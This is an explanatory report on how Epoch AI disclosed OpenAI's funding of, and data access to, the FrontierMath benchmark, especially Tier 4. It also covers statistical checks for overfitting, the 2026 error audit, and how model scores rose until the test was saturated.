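# FrontierMath Tier 4: how Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding and data access

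## What was FrontierMath, and why was Epoch AI criticised in January 2025?

FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test, of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, uses to measure the mathematical ability of AI models. The base set, Tiers 1-3, began as 300 problems ranging from undergraduate to early research level. In mid-2025, Epoch completed Tier 4, an expansion of 50 research-level problems. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, commissioned both sets. Epoch removed twelve problems in a June 2026 correction, leaving 295 in Tiers 1-3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

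In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the base FrontierMath set and could read most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this while they were working on them. Epoch apologised and promised to be open about such arrangements for the harder set it was then preparing for OpenAI.

Epoch AI depends mostly on donations. The largest donor on its *Funders* page is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch also does contract work for companies whose models it tests, including Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI. The *Funders* page lists the development of FrontierMath as work with OpenAI in 2024/25, but gives no amount.

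### Why the problems stay private

A language model learns from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test question and its answer, the model may answer from memory, and its score then shows little about its mathematical ability. Epoch therefore asked for unpublished problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath*, the launch announcement, that more than 60 mathematicians contributed and that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a whole number or some other object that a program can check, such as a matrix, and is large or intricate enough that a guess has less than a 1% chance of success. None of the six leading models that Epoch tried at the launch solved more than 2% of the problems, while top models at the time scored above 90% on older tests.

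Because a program does the marking, a company that holds both the problems and the answers can run the whole test whenever it likes. The crudest way to exploit this access is to add the problems and worked solutions to the model's training data. The model later recalls them, and its score rises without a matching improvement on new problems.

A developer can also benefit from the test without training on its problems. AI companies build many experimental versions of a model and need to measure which changes help. A team with access to FrontierMath could test every version on it and keep only the changes that raise the score, a practice researchers call hill climbing. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, saw no problem with a private test that Epoch applied only to new releases, but thought that a test OpenAI could run at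 will might well speed up its work. The post describes a more specialised use, in which the company uses the problems to check a second model that grades the steps of the first model's reasoning, but does not claim that OpenAI did this. Another commenter doubted that the advantage was large, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a comparable set with little delay.

FrontierMath also had publicity value, which didn't depend on any misuse of the data. A high score on a famously hard test helps to sell a model, especially if the public believes the tester is independent. Epoch launched FrontierMath with remarks on its difficulty from Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, who have both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Another mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, had told the journal *Science* that if AI got anywhere on these problems it was "game over for mathematicians".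 He later complained in *Open open benchmarks*, an online discussion begun by Ericson and Rute (2025), that he had been tricked into saying so, and called the whole affair a publicity stunt.

### From the launch to the apology

According to Scientific American, Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, to join the project in September 2024. Epoch announced the benchmark on 8 November, but the paper describing it did not mention who had funded the project.

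On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2%. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that OpenAI used the comparison in its marketing materials. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper with a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Epoch did not disclose in the footnote that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and had most of the solutions.

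OpenAI had run the test itself, without Epoch's involvement, and Epoch's own later measurements were lower. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% in Epoch's results by September 2025. The newer GPT-5 came closest at 24.83%, and o3 ranked fifth. The gap does not establish that OpenAI misused its access. Epoch suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed it more computing time, or tested it on an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, where Epoch used 290.

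The headline figure also did not show which problems o3 had solved. Only the hardest quarter of the set was as difficult as the benchmark's reputation suggested. About another quarter was at the level of olympiads, the competitions for gifted school students, so in principle o3 could have reached 25% on the olympiad-level problems alone. However, Glazer wrote that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers, though it probably still struggled with the hardest. Among the problems that Epoch had seen models solve, he put about 40% in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3.

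By mid-January 2025, a contractor on the project, writing on LessWrong as "meemi", had pointed out that Epoch had told the mathematicians nothing about OpenAI's involvement, even after 20 December. According to The Decoder's account of the post, the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the comments. He called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be transparent, especially with the mathematicians. He also confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Within days, on 21 January, *Fortune* reported the exchange in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025). Two days later Epoch published a fuller statement of the terms.

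### What OpenAI had bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described its deal with OpenAI on 23 January. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, which made up the core of the benchmark. Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no comparable access. Epoch added that it had approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, and that the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

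OpenAI would have the statements and solutions of all 300 problems except a held-out set of 50. Epoch's description of this set changed within a week. Besiroglu wrote of a hold-out set "unseen by OpenAI" that let Epoch verify results independently, as though it already existed. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for the 25% score until it had run its own test, though he personally thought the score was legitimate. The economist Paul Romer quotes him in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. In the statement of 23 January, Epoch said that the set was still unfinished and that OpenAI would receive the 50 problem statements but not the solutions.

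Withholding only the solutions is a weaker safeguard than the word "unseen" suggests. A company that has just the problem statements cannot simply train on Epoch's answers or score its experimental models automatically, but it can study the kind of problem that is coming or pay mathematicians to solve them, as Romer objected. The set was eventually created. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, by the time Epoch tested that model in 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1-3 and the solutions to 237 of them, but not to the other 53.

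For the rest of the material, Epoch relied on a promise from OpenAI. Besiroglu disclosed what he called "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the problems and solutions in training. Because the agreement was unwritten, outsiders have no text to examine. As he described it, it covered only training, so it did not rule out hill climbing, which involves no training on the test. Epoch's statement of 23 January does not mention the agreement.

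OpenAI's own denial went further. Its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3", o1's successor. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. Bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, collected these reasons along with the other statements. If McAleese's account is true, OpenAI neither trained these two models on the test nor used it to guide their development. The dates make this fairly plausible, since Glazer joined the project in September and OpenAI announced o3 in December. But nobody outside the company could check the account, and it didn't cover the models after o3, which OpenAI would develop with the problems in its possession from the start.

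### Two accounts of one contract

Besiroglu first said that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding and data access because its contract prevented it from disclosing either until around the launch of o3. On this account, Epoch was at fault for accepting the restriction.

Epoch gave a different account in its statement of 23 January, writing that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch did need OpenAI's permission to make OpenAI's involvement public, which it requested before the November launch and received before the o3 announcement.

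The two accounts are consistent if "the source of the funding" means the name of the company. Epoch could then have told every contributor that an AI developer was paying, as long as it did not say which one. Besiroglu's reply supports this reading. He wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, though not systematically, about funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab. If the contract had prohibited any mention of an industry sponsor, those conversations would have breached it.

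But if only the name was secret, the contract does not explain why many contributors were not told there was a sponsor, and some of the blame shifts to Epoch, which conceded in its statement that it should have been more systematic. The omission mattered to at least some of them. One contributor, a mathematician, wrote in a comment under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that an industry sponsor could be inferred and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. This contributor drafted an email to withdraw, but stayed and did not regret it. Contributors who had not guessed could not take the sponsor into account when deciding whether to stay.

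Besiroglu said that the contract also kept OpenAI's data access secret. Epoch later said only that it could have mentioned an AI company's sponsorship, and did not say whether it could have warned contributors that the sponsor would receive their solutions. A mathematician might reasonably accept a company's money for a test that only Epoch would run, but still object to giving the company the answers.

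By 20 December, Epoch was free to name OpenAI, and it did. It acknowledged in January that it had not explained the ownership and access terms when it named OpenAI. It explained them almost five weeks later, after a contractor had complained in public. The earlier secrecy about OpenAI's name does not account for this delay, and nothing in either account suggests that the contract required it.

### What Epoch promised

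In the same statement, Epoch announced that OpenAI had commissioned an expansion of FrontierMath with even harder problems, which would become Tier 4. Epoch's promises were about disclosure, and it said they applied to "this and future work", which includes Tier 4. It did not promise to stop another client from owning a benchmark, to withhold future problems from whoever paid for them, or to put the ban on training in writing.

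Epoch wrote that the public and all future contributors would "receive clear information about industry sponsorship and data access agreements from the outset". It said it would make sure contributors had access to this information "before participating", and would "proactively publicly disclose benchmark sponsorship and data access agreements".

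## What did Epoch disclose about OpenAI's part in Tier 4?

Epoch disclosed more about Tier 4 than it had about the first FrontierMath problems, and sooner. In January 2025, months before the set was complete, Epoch announced that OpenAI had commissioned it. Epoch stated on its website for a problem-writing meeting in May that OpenAI had access to everything except some held-out problems. By October it had published that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and that Epoch withholds the other 20 entirely. It is less clear what Epoch told the mathematicians who wrote problems before the May meeting, and its funding notices leave out several terms of the deal.

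### How Epoch collected the problems

Epoch began asking mathematicians for research-level problems in early 2025, at first with limited success. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025) reports that the first requests offered money for a particular type of problem. Many recipients did not know the sender and thought the offer wasn't credible, or had no interest in the money. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem they wrote that OpenAI's model o4-mini failed to solve.

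To speed up the work, Epoch held a two-day symposium in Berkeley, California. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* gives the dates as 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch advertised the event on social media and wrote to some mathematicians directly. It asked some of those interested to send a draft problem and speak with Glazer, its lead mathematician. About 30 people took part. Epoch paid for their travel and lodging, gave each a $1,500 stipend, and grouped them by field, such as number theory or combinatorics.

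As in the base set, each problem needed an answer that a program could check and that a guess would almost never match. If the solution required heavy computation, the author had to supply scripts that ran in under an hour on standard hardware. The participants spent most of the first day testing their draft problems on AI models. Asok writes that a model sometimes reached the right answer by solving a simpler, related problem, an approach that a human examiner would have failed.

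Scientific American reported that by the end of the weekend the group had found ten questions that o4-mini could not solve. If the symposium produced only those ten, most of the 50 finished problems came from other stages of the project, and what Epoch told those earlier authors matters at least as much as what it told people at the symposium.

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań who wrote one of the Tier 4 problems, told Research in Poland (2025) that his solution ran to 13 dense pages and was "essentially my buried scientific work". An author in his position could reasonably want to know whether an AI company would receive it. Epoch launched the finished set of 50 problems in July 2025, publishing two as samples and keeping the other 48 private for testing models.

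### What Epoch told the authors

Epoch had promised in January that contributors would be able to learn about funding and data access before they took part. The best evidence that it kept this promise is the symposium's website. Under the heading "Supported by OpenAI", Epoch thanked the company for its financial support and wrote that OpenAI could see the data "for evaluations", except for some held-out problems.

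Epoch wrote the page in the future tense and explained what it expected of accepted participants, including a problem prepared in advance. Unless it added the notice about OpenAI later, applicants could find out before committing who was paying and who would see their work. Many contributors to the first FrontierMath problems had no such opportunity.

The notice still did not specify how many problems Epoch would hold out, or whether it would withhold the problem statements as well as the solutions. An author therefore could not estimate the chance that OpenAI would receive a particular problem. For the private problems, that chance turned out to be more than half. Even before the set was complete, Epoch could have given a planned count, as it had in January for the 50 held-out problems in the base set.

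In his reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that began the January dispute, Besiroglu said Epoch would strive to give future contributors clearer information about "funding sources, data access, and usage purposes". Epoch left out usage purposes when it made its formal promises a few days later. The symposium site partly covers them with the words "for evaluations". An author can learn from this that OpenAI may test models on the problems, but not whether it would test a finished model once or experimental versions repeatedly, and Epoch did not mention training.

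There is little evidence of what Epoch told mathematicians about OpenAI if they wrote problems before the symposium. Asok describes how Epoch recruited them but does not mention OpenAI's funding or what Epoch told them about the company. His subject was how mathematicians and AI models interacted, so the omission does not show that Epoch kept them uninformed. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had commissioned the first 300 problems, but not who would receive the new ones.

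The participants signed nondisclosure agreements. The magazine described the gathering as secret and reported that mathematicians on the project could communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems from it. Asok disputes that the meeting was secret in any dramatic sense. By his account, the agreement covered only information related to the problems and did not prevent participants from talking publicly about the sponsor. In 2024, by contrast, Epoch could not name OpenAI without the company's permission.

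Epoch disclosed less in another invitation that spring, *FrontierMath competition*, which does not name OpenAI. It offered mathematicians $150 each, plus a share of $10,000 in prizes, to spend an afternoon in March solving problems so that Epoch could compare people with AI models. The omission is weak evidence of a broken promise, since the contestants were not writing problems that OpenAI would receive, and Epoch may have told them about the company after they signed up.

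### What the public learned, and when

Epoch promised to name the sponsor of Tier 4 from the outset, and did so in the same statement. It took longer to explain data access.

It is unclear what Epoch said about OpenAI when it launched Tier 4 in July 2025. The newsletter *Import AI 420* (Clark, 2025) quoted several passages from the announcement, which covered the number of problems, their authors and their difficulty, but not funding or data access. Clark, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was writing about how hard the test was and may have left out a disclosure.

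Epoch AI also put a notice on the web page where it reports Tier 4 scores, though it is unclear when. Epoch wrote that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", and referred readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details.

The earliest known publication of the exact numbers is Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an October 2025 post comparing three models. Epoch wrote that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch held out the other 20 problems and solutions. Unless Epoch published these numbers earlier, the public waited about three months after the launch for them. Epoch was quicker with the base set, mentioning its 53 held-out problems in a social media post in March 2025.

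When it tested GPT-5.4 in 2026, Epoch AI gave the figures for both sets together:

| | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problem statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| Problem statements Epoch withholds | 0 | 20 |
| Solutions Epoch withholds | 53 | 20 |

Tier 4 is better protected than Tiers 1-3. Epoch withholds 42% of the Tier 4 solutions from OpenAI, compared with 18% in the lower tiers. It also withholds the statements of the same 20 Tier 4 problems, so OpenAI can't study them in advance, as it can with the held-out problems in Tiers 1-3. The vague notice on the symposium site therefore made the arrangement sound worse than it was, which makes it less likely that Epoch left out the numbers to hide something embarrassing.

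By contrast, the phrase "a subset of the benchmark" could easily have led a reader who saw only the notice on the results page to greatly underestimate OpenAI's access. Across all four tiers, OpenAI had the statements of 318 of the 338 private problems (94%) and the solutions to 265 (78%).

To test an OpenAI model on even the 20 withheld problems, Epoch has to send it the problem statements, and in some cases Epoch staff entered them by hand on the ChatGPT website. The problems' authors also tried their drafts on commercial models, using what Research in Poland calls incognito mode. Epoch marks the answers itself, so it does not need to send the solutions, but the statements stay unseen only if OpenAI does not search its records for them.

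Commenters under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* discussed this risk for the earlier problems. One thought such a search was somewhat unlikely, and put the odds against it at two to one or higher, because of the bad publicity, employees' discomfort and the company's privacy rules. Another pointed out that OpenAI offers some customers a service that keeps no records of what they send.

### Disclosure beside the results

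Since October 2025, Epoch has continued to distinguish shared from held-out problems when it announces notable Tier 4 scores. It reported separate results for the two groups in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* in January 2026, and again in its post on GPT-5.4. This is more useful than a notice on a page about funding, because readers learn of OpenAI's access while they are judging an OpenAI model's score. In the January post, however, Epoch mentioned OpenAI's access but not its funding.

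On the original results page, Epoch AI also disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation of its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch added that it had signed no nondisclosure agreement with xAI and that it published all results regardless of performance. The notice about OpenAI on that page contains no similar statements about confidentiality or editorial control.

The published division is now out of date. In June 2026 Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems because of errors, leaving 41 private problems. On the page for the corrected version, Epoch repeats the general notice about OpenAI but does not say how many of the seven came from the held-out set. If Epoch has not moved any problems between the two sets, it still withholds between 13 and 20 from OpenAI.

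### What Epoch's notices leave out

Epoch has turned its January promise into a standing policy. On its *Funders* page, it states that it is "committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". It also lists questions it asks before taking on a partner, including whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether Epoch can release the work publicly, and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence. None of the questions concerns who will own a benchmark or see its answers. OpenAI could therefore meet all these criteria and still receive most of a test that Epoch uses to compare it with its competitors.

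The policy also does not commit Epoch to publishing the price or the contract. Epoch's *Funders* page gives no amounts for work for any client, including OpenAI, and its FrontierMath entry does not separate Tier 4 from the base set. Coefficient Giving also funded the benchmark, with $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements.

Outsiders can make only a rough estimate of what Tier 4 cost. If Epoch paid $7,500 for each of the 50 problems and $1,500 to each of 30 symposium participants, those payments came to $420,000, before salaries and travel. OpenAI probably paid more than Epoch spent, since Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its public research. For the earlier problems, a commenter under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate a cost of $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems, when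 OpenAI had commissioned 300.

Epoch summarised the contract for the base set in January 2025. It did not reproduce the contract or say whether the same terms apply to Tier 4, either in that summary or in its later posts about Tier 4 scores. On its results pages, Epoch refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement, which may include terms missing from the posts and the *Funders* page.

In January, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI owned the first 300 problems, "as is typical of commissioned work", but did not explicitly say who would own the harder ones. The contractor meemi took this to mean that OpenAI would, which is the natural reading. Epoch withholds 20 of the harder problems, but this is consistent with that reading, because OpenAI also owns the base-set problems whose solutions it cannot see.

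The most important omission is whether OpenAI may train on the 28 problems it received. Neither the *Funders* page nor Epoch's posts about Tier 4 scores mention a written or verbal ban on this, and Besiroglu's "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on FrontierMath dates from before Tier 4 was complete. Commenters had urged Epoch in January to get the promise in writing, and one offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the benchmark replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, since it was unclear how anyone would check it and developers often train on test data without noticing. The first commenter agreed, but thought a signed promise would expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower showed that the company had broken it.

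## Can Tier 4 scores be trusted when OpenAI has seen part of the test?

OpenAI's models have done worse on the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. Their scores are therefore unlikely to come from memorised answers, but the comparison is too crude to rule out a smaller advantage. The comparison also became less useful as models improved, and by September 2026 the best of them was solving almost the whole test.

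### Comparing the two sets

Epoch can score the shared and held-out problems separately to look for overfitting, where a model does better on problems it has trained on than on comparable ones it has not seen. Outsiders therefore do not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath.

Epoch has published enough to make the comparison for three OpenAI models. The last column below shows the results of Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups, on Epoch's counts. Each result is the probability of a gap at least this unusual, in either direction, if the model were equally likely to solve a problem from either set. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%.

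| Model | Shared problems solved (of 28) | Held-out problems solved (of 20) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 7% |

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro once on the ChatGPT website and once through OpenAI's API. The model solved six problems each time, but not the same six, so the table counts the eight it solved at least once. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems and credited GPT-5 Pro with one of them, but did not say which set that problem belonged to.

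Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" when it published GPT-5.2 Pro's results. The number of failures supports this conclusion. A model that had memorised the solutions to the 28 shared problems should solve nearly all of them, but GPT-5.2 Pro failed on 23 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 21. Epoch later found that some of its reference answers were wrong, but this cannot explain the failures, because a model that repeated a wrong reference answer would have received credit.

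A harder version of one problem gave Epoch another check. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he suggested a more challenging version, and the model solved that too. If Hass devised this version only after seeing the result, OpenAI could not have given the model the answer in advance. But this is only one problem, and a model that had learned the original solution might have found the new version easier.

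Models sometimes reached correct answers without using the mathematics a problem's author intended. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, judged the solutions to two of his problems valid but said they relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI allows models to search the web during the test, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint, according to Epoch AI. Both kinds of shortcut can make a model look better at research than it is, even without access to Epoch's data.

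### What the comparison could miss

With so few problems, only a very large advantage on the shared problems would be statistically significant. Suppose a model solves 6 of the 20 held-out problems, or 30%. It would have to solve 17 of the 28 shared problems, or 61%, for Fisher's test to give a probability below 5%. If it solved 16, the probability would be about 8%.

If the two sets were equally hard, a model with no unfair help would solve about 8 of the shared problems in this example. Access to the answers could give it eight more, raising its total from 14 to 22 and its score on the whole test from 29% to 46%, without producing a statistically significant difference between the two sets. Eight problems would matter a great deal in a ranking, since GPT-5 Pro led Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem when it set its record in October 2025.

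The sets may not be equally hard, either. In its posts about these scores, Epoch does not explain how it chose the 20 held-out problems. GPT-5.2 Pro's results suggest that the held-out problems were easier, since a gap that wide would be unusual if the sets were equally hard. The other two models' results also suggest this, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because successive models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved.

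An easier held-out set could hide overfitting. If OpenAI's access had raised the number of shared problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved from two to five, the model would still have done much better on the held-out set, where it solved ten, and the published figures would look just as reassuring.

Scores from other developers' models would help distinguish between the two explanations, because only OpenAI has access to the shared set. If models from Google and Anthropic also solved about 18% of the shared problems and 50% of the held-out ones, the gap would reflect a difference in difficulty. If they did much worse than OpenAI's models on the shared problems but equally well on the held-out ones, OpenAI's access would be the more likely cause.

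Epoch should be able to work this out, since it runs all the models on the same private problems. In October it tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy alongside GPT-5 Pro, but split only GPT-5 Pro's score by set. Epoch also didn't split any rival's score in its posts on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The models tested in October solved too few problems to settle much, but later models could provide a useful baseline.

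Even a good baseline might not reveal hill climbing, which means using test scores to steer development. Changes that help with the shared problems would probably help with similar held-out problems too, so both scores would rise. The improvement would be real, at least for this kind of mathematics, but the shared problems would have given OpenAI a way to achieve it that its competitors lacked.

In Tiers 1-3, the difference was in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Epoch reported that this gap was not statistically significant. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the data are compatible with both no advantage and an advantage of more than 20 percentage points.

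### The 2026 audit

Many of the problems turned out to contain errors. Epoch AI repaired two of them in January 2026. The first had a faulty marking program, so Epoch could re-mark the answers that models had already given. The second had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%.

In an 11 May notice on the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI wrote that a later, wider AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

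The final count was higher. On 12 June Epoch released version 2, for which it had corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. So 19 of the original 50 (38%) had errors. Across all four tiers, it corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%).

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), the Epoch AI newsletter that announced the new version, called the errors "small but critical". Models ranked in a similar order on the corrected problems, but all scored higher. A wrong reference answer penalises a model that solves the problem correctly. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were private and no model could get credit for them, even a perfect model could have scored only 60% on the old version. The actual maximum was probably higher, since models may have solved some of the faulty problems anyway.

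The stable rankings are weak evidence that OpenAI's models had not memorised the reference answers. Models that had memorised them would have received credit for repeating Epoch's mistakes, and should have lost ground to their rivals once Epoch corrected those mistakes. Epoch could test this directly by counting how often each company's models gave the same wrong answer as the reference solution, and checking whether OpenAI's did so more often on shared problems. Epoch reported no such check in the newsletter or on the version 2 results page.

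OpenAI was involved in the audit, though it is unclear how much. Epoch AI lists "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI, without giving a dollar amount or the terms. The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, which suggests this one was worth at least that much.

The fullest account of how the audit began is *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). It reports that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then began an independent audit, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one.

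Epoch did not mention OpenAI when it announced version 2 in its June newsletter, and its general notice about the company on the results page did not connect OpenAI with the audit. On the main page, the line "This project is supported by OpenAI" appears below the May notice and could refer to the review or to the whole benchmark. A company that pays to correct a test on which it competes has an obvious conflict of interest. There is little sign that OpenAI benefited, however, since an Anthropic model was in first place when the new version went online.

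The audit may also have weakened the held-out set. A reviewer normally has to see a reference solution to check it for errors. If Epoch gave GPT-5.5 the held-out solutions as well as the problem statements, it sent OpenAI's servers material that an ordinary test run does not require. Epoch could have avoided this by comparing the model's answers with its own, or by using a service that keeps no records. In its notices about version 2, Epoch does not say which method it used or whether OpenAI's staff saw any held-out material.

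Epoch has not published separate scores for the two sets in version 2 either. Probably 13 to 20 of that version's 41 private problems are still held out.

### Almost every problem solved

Scores rose from about 5% to almost 98% in 14 months, but the audit makes the older scores hard to compare with the newer ones. The table gives the leading score on several dates.

| Date | Model | Version | Tier 4 score |
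|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | 1 | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% |

Claude Fable 5's result is useful because its developer, Anthropic, does not have OpenAI's access to the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts OpenAI's best model in that comparison at about 75%. Both companies' models ran on Epoch's standard software. As recently as early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10%. A developer could therefore reach a very high score without the shared problems, and OpenAI lost the lead despite having them.

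OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also reports a record for Astra on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, which combines several tests.

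Astra's score matches 40 correct answers out of 41. If it covers all the private problems, Astra solved at least 12 of 13 or 19 of 20 held-out problems, depending on how many remain. Leaked solutions to the shared set could not produce that result. They could still affect the ranking, since Astra leads Fable 5 by only four problems, a gap small enough to arise by chance.

This reasoning assumes that OpenAI still hadn't seen the held-out problems, which the announcement leaves in some doubt. In a general note on its results, OpenAI wrote that the GPT evaluations "were run in our research environment or via our API", which outside testers can also use. It did not specify which applied to Tier 4, or who ran the test. If Epoch ran it through the API, OpenAI need not have had the held-out solutions. If OpenAI ran and marked all 41 problems itself, it must have had the held-out statements and answers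 by then. Alternatively, OpenAI may have tested Astra several times on only the shared problems, since an average over repeated runs could also be 97.6%.

In September 量子位 reported that Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch had declared the test saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show which of the best models was better. Epoch had once written beside its sample problems that some might resist AI for decades. Pantone, who wrote the last problem, said that the model's solution was close to his own this time, with no numerical shortcut. The claim that every problem has been solved counts successes by any model in any run, so it is consistent with Astra missing one in the run that produced its score.

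The newest models solve nearly all the problems, so the held-out comparison is almost useless for them. If a model misses only one of 41 problems, the difference between its scores on the two sets cannot be statistically significant, whichever set contains that problem. Epoch could still provide useful evidence by publishing older models' version 2 scores on each set, especially for models that solved about half the problems.

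Epoch has also begun using questions that mathematicians have not yet answered, so no developer can obtain the solutions in advance. One of these tests, FrontierMath Erdős, requires a complete proof that a computer can check. 量子位 reported in September that Astra solved 2 of the test's 68 problems.

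## Did critics think the new disclosure was enough?

Very few people have publicly judged the terms of Tier 4. Most criticism of Epoch dates from January 2025, months before the set was finished, and later papers on the subject, from 2025 and 2026, still discussed the first deal. With Tier 4, Epoch did most of what critics concerned mainly with secrecy had asked for. But it again gave OpenAI more than half of the problems, even though other critics had objected to the company having them.

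### Comments on Tier 4 itself

Two comments from January 2025 concerned Tier 4, the harder problem set that Epoch had just announced. One was by meemi, the contractor whose post began the dispute. meemi started to write that Epoch's statement did not discuss Tier 4, then broke off with "Oh I'm so sorry" and added that OpenAI would own those problems too. The words may express dismay at the ownership, or only apologise for misreading the statement. The disappointment meemi then expressed was about Epoch's marketing of the benchmark as secure, which the statement had not addressed.

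In the other comment, a LessWrong user advised Epoch not to give OpenAI the harder problems at all, because the company might break its promise not to train on them if doing so would speed up its progress. Epoch followed this advice only in part, by withholding 20 of the 48 private problems.

By late April 2025, three Epoch employees, including Besiroglu, had left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. LessWrong users began to argue about Epoch's motives, and two of them brought up FrontierMath, though neither comment was about Tier 4. One questioned whether Epoch existed to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, citing the departures, the FrontierMath funding and the views of Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who favours faster AI development. The same user praised Epoch for being unusually open about its motives, but wrote that OpenAI "allegedly" had access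 to the benchmark, which Epoch had confirmed three months earlier. The other thought that Epoch did good work informing the public but that it was "much less clear" whether FrontierMath had been good.

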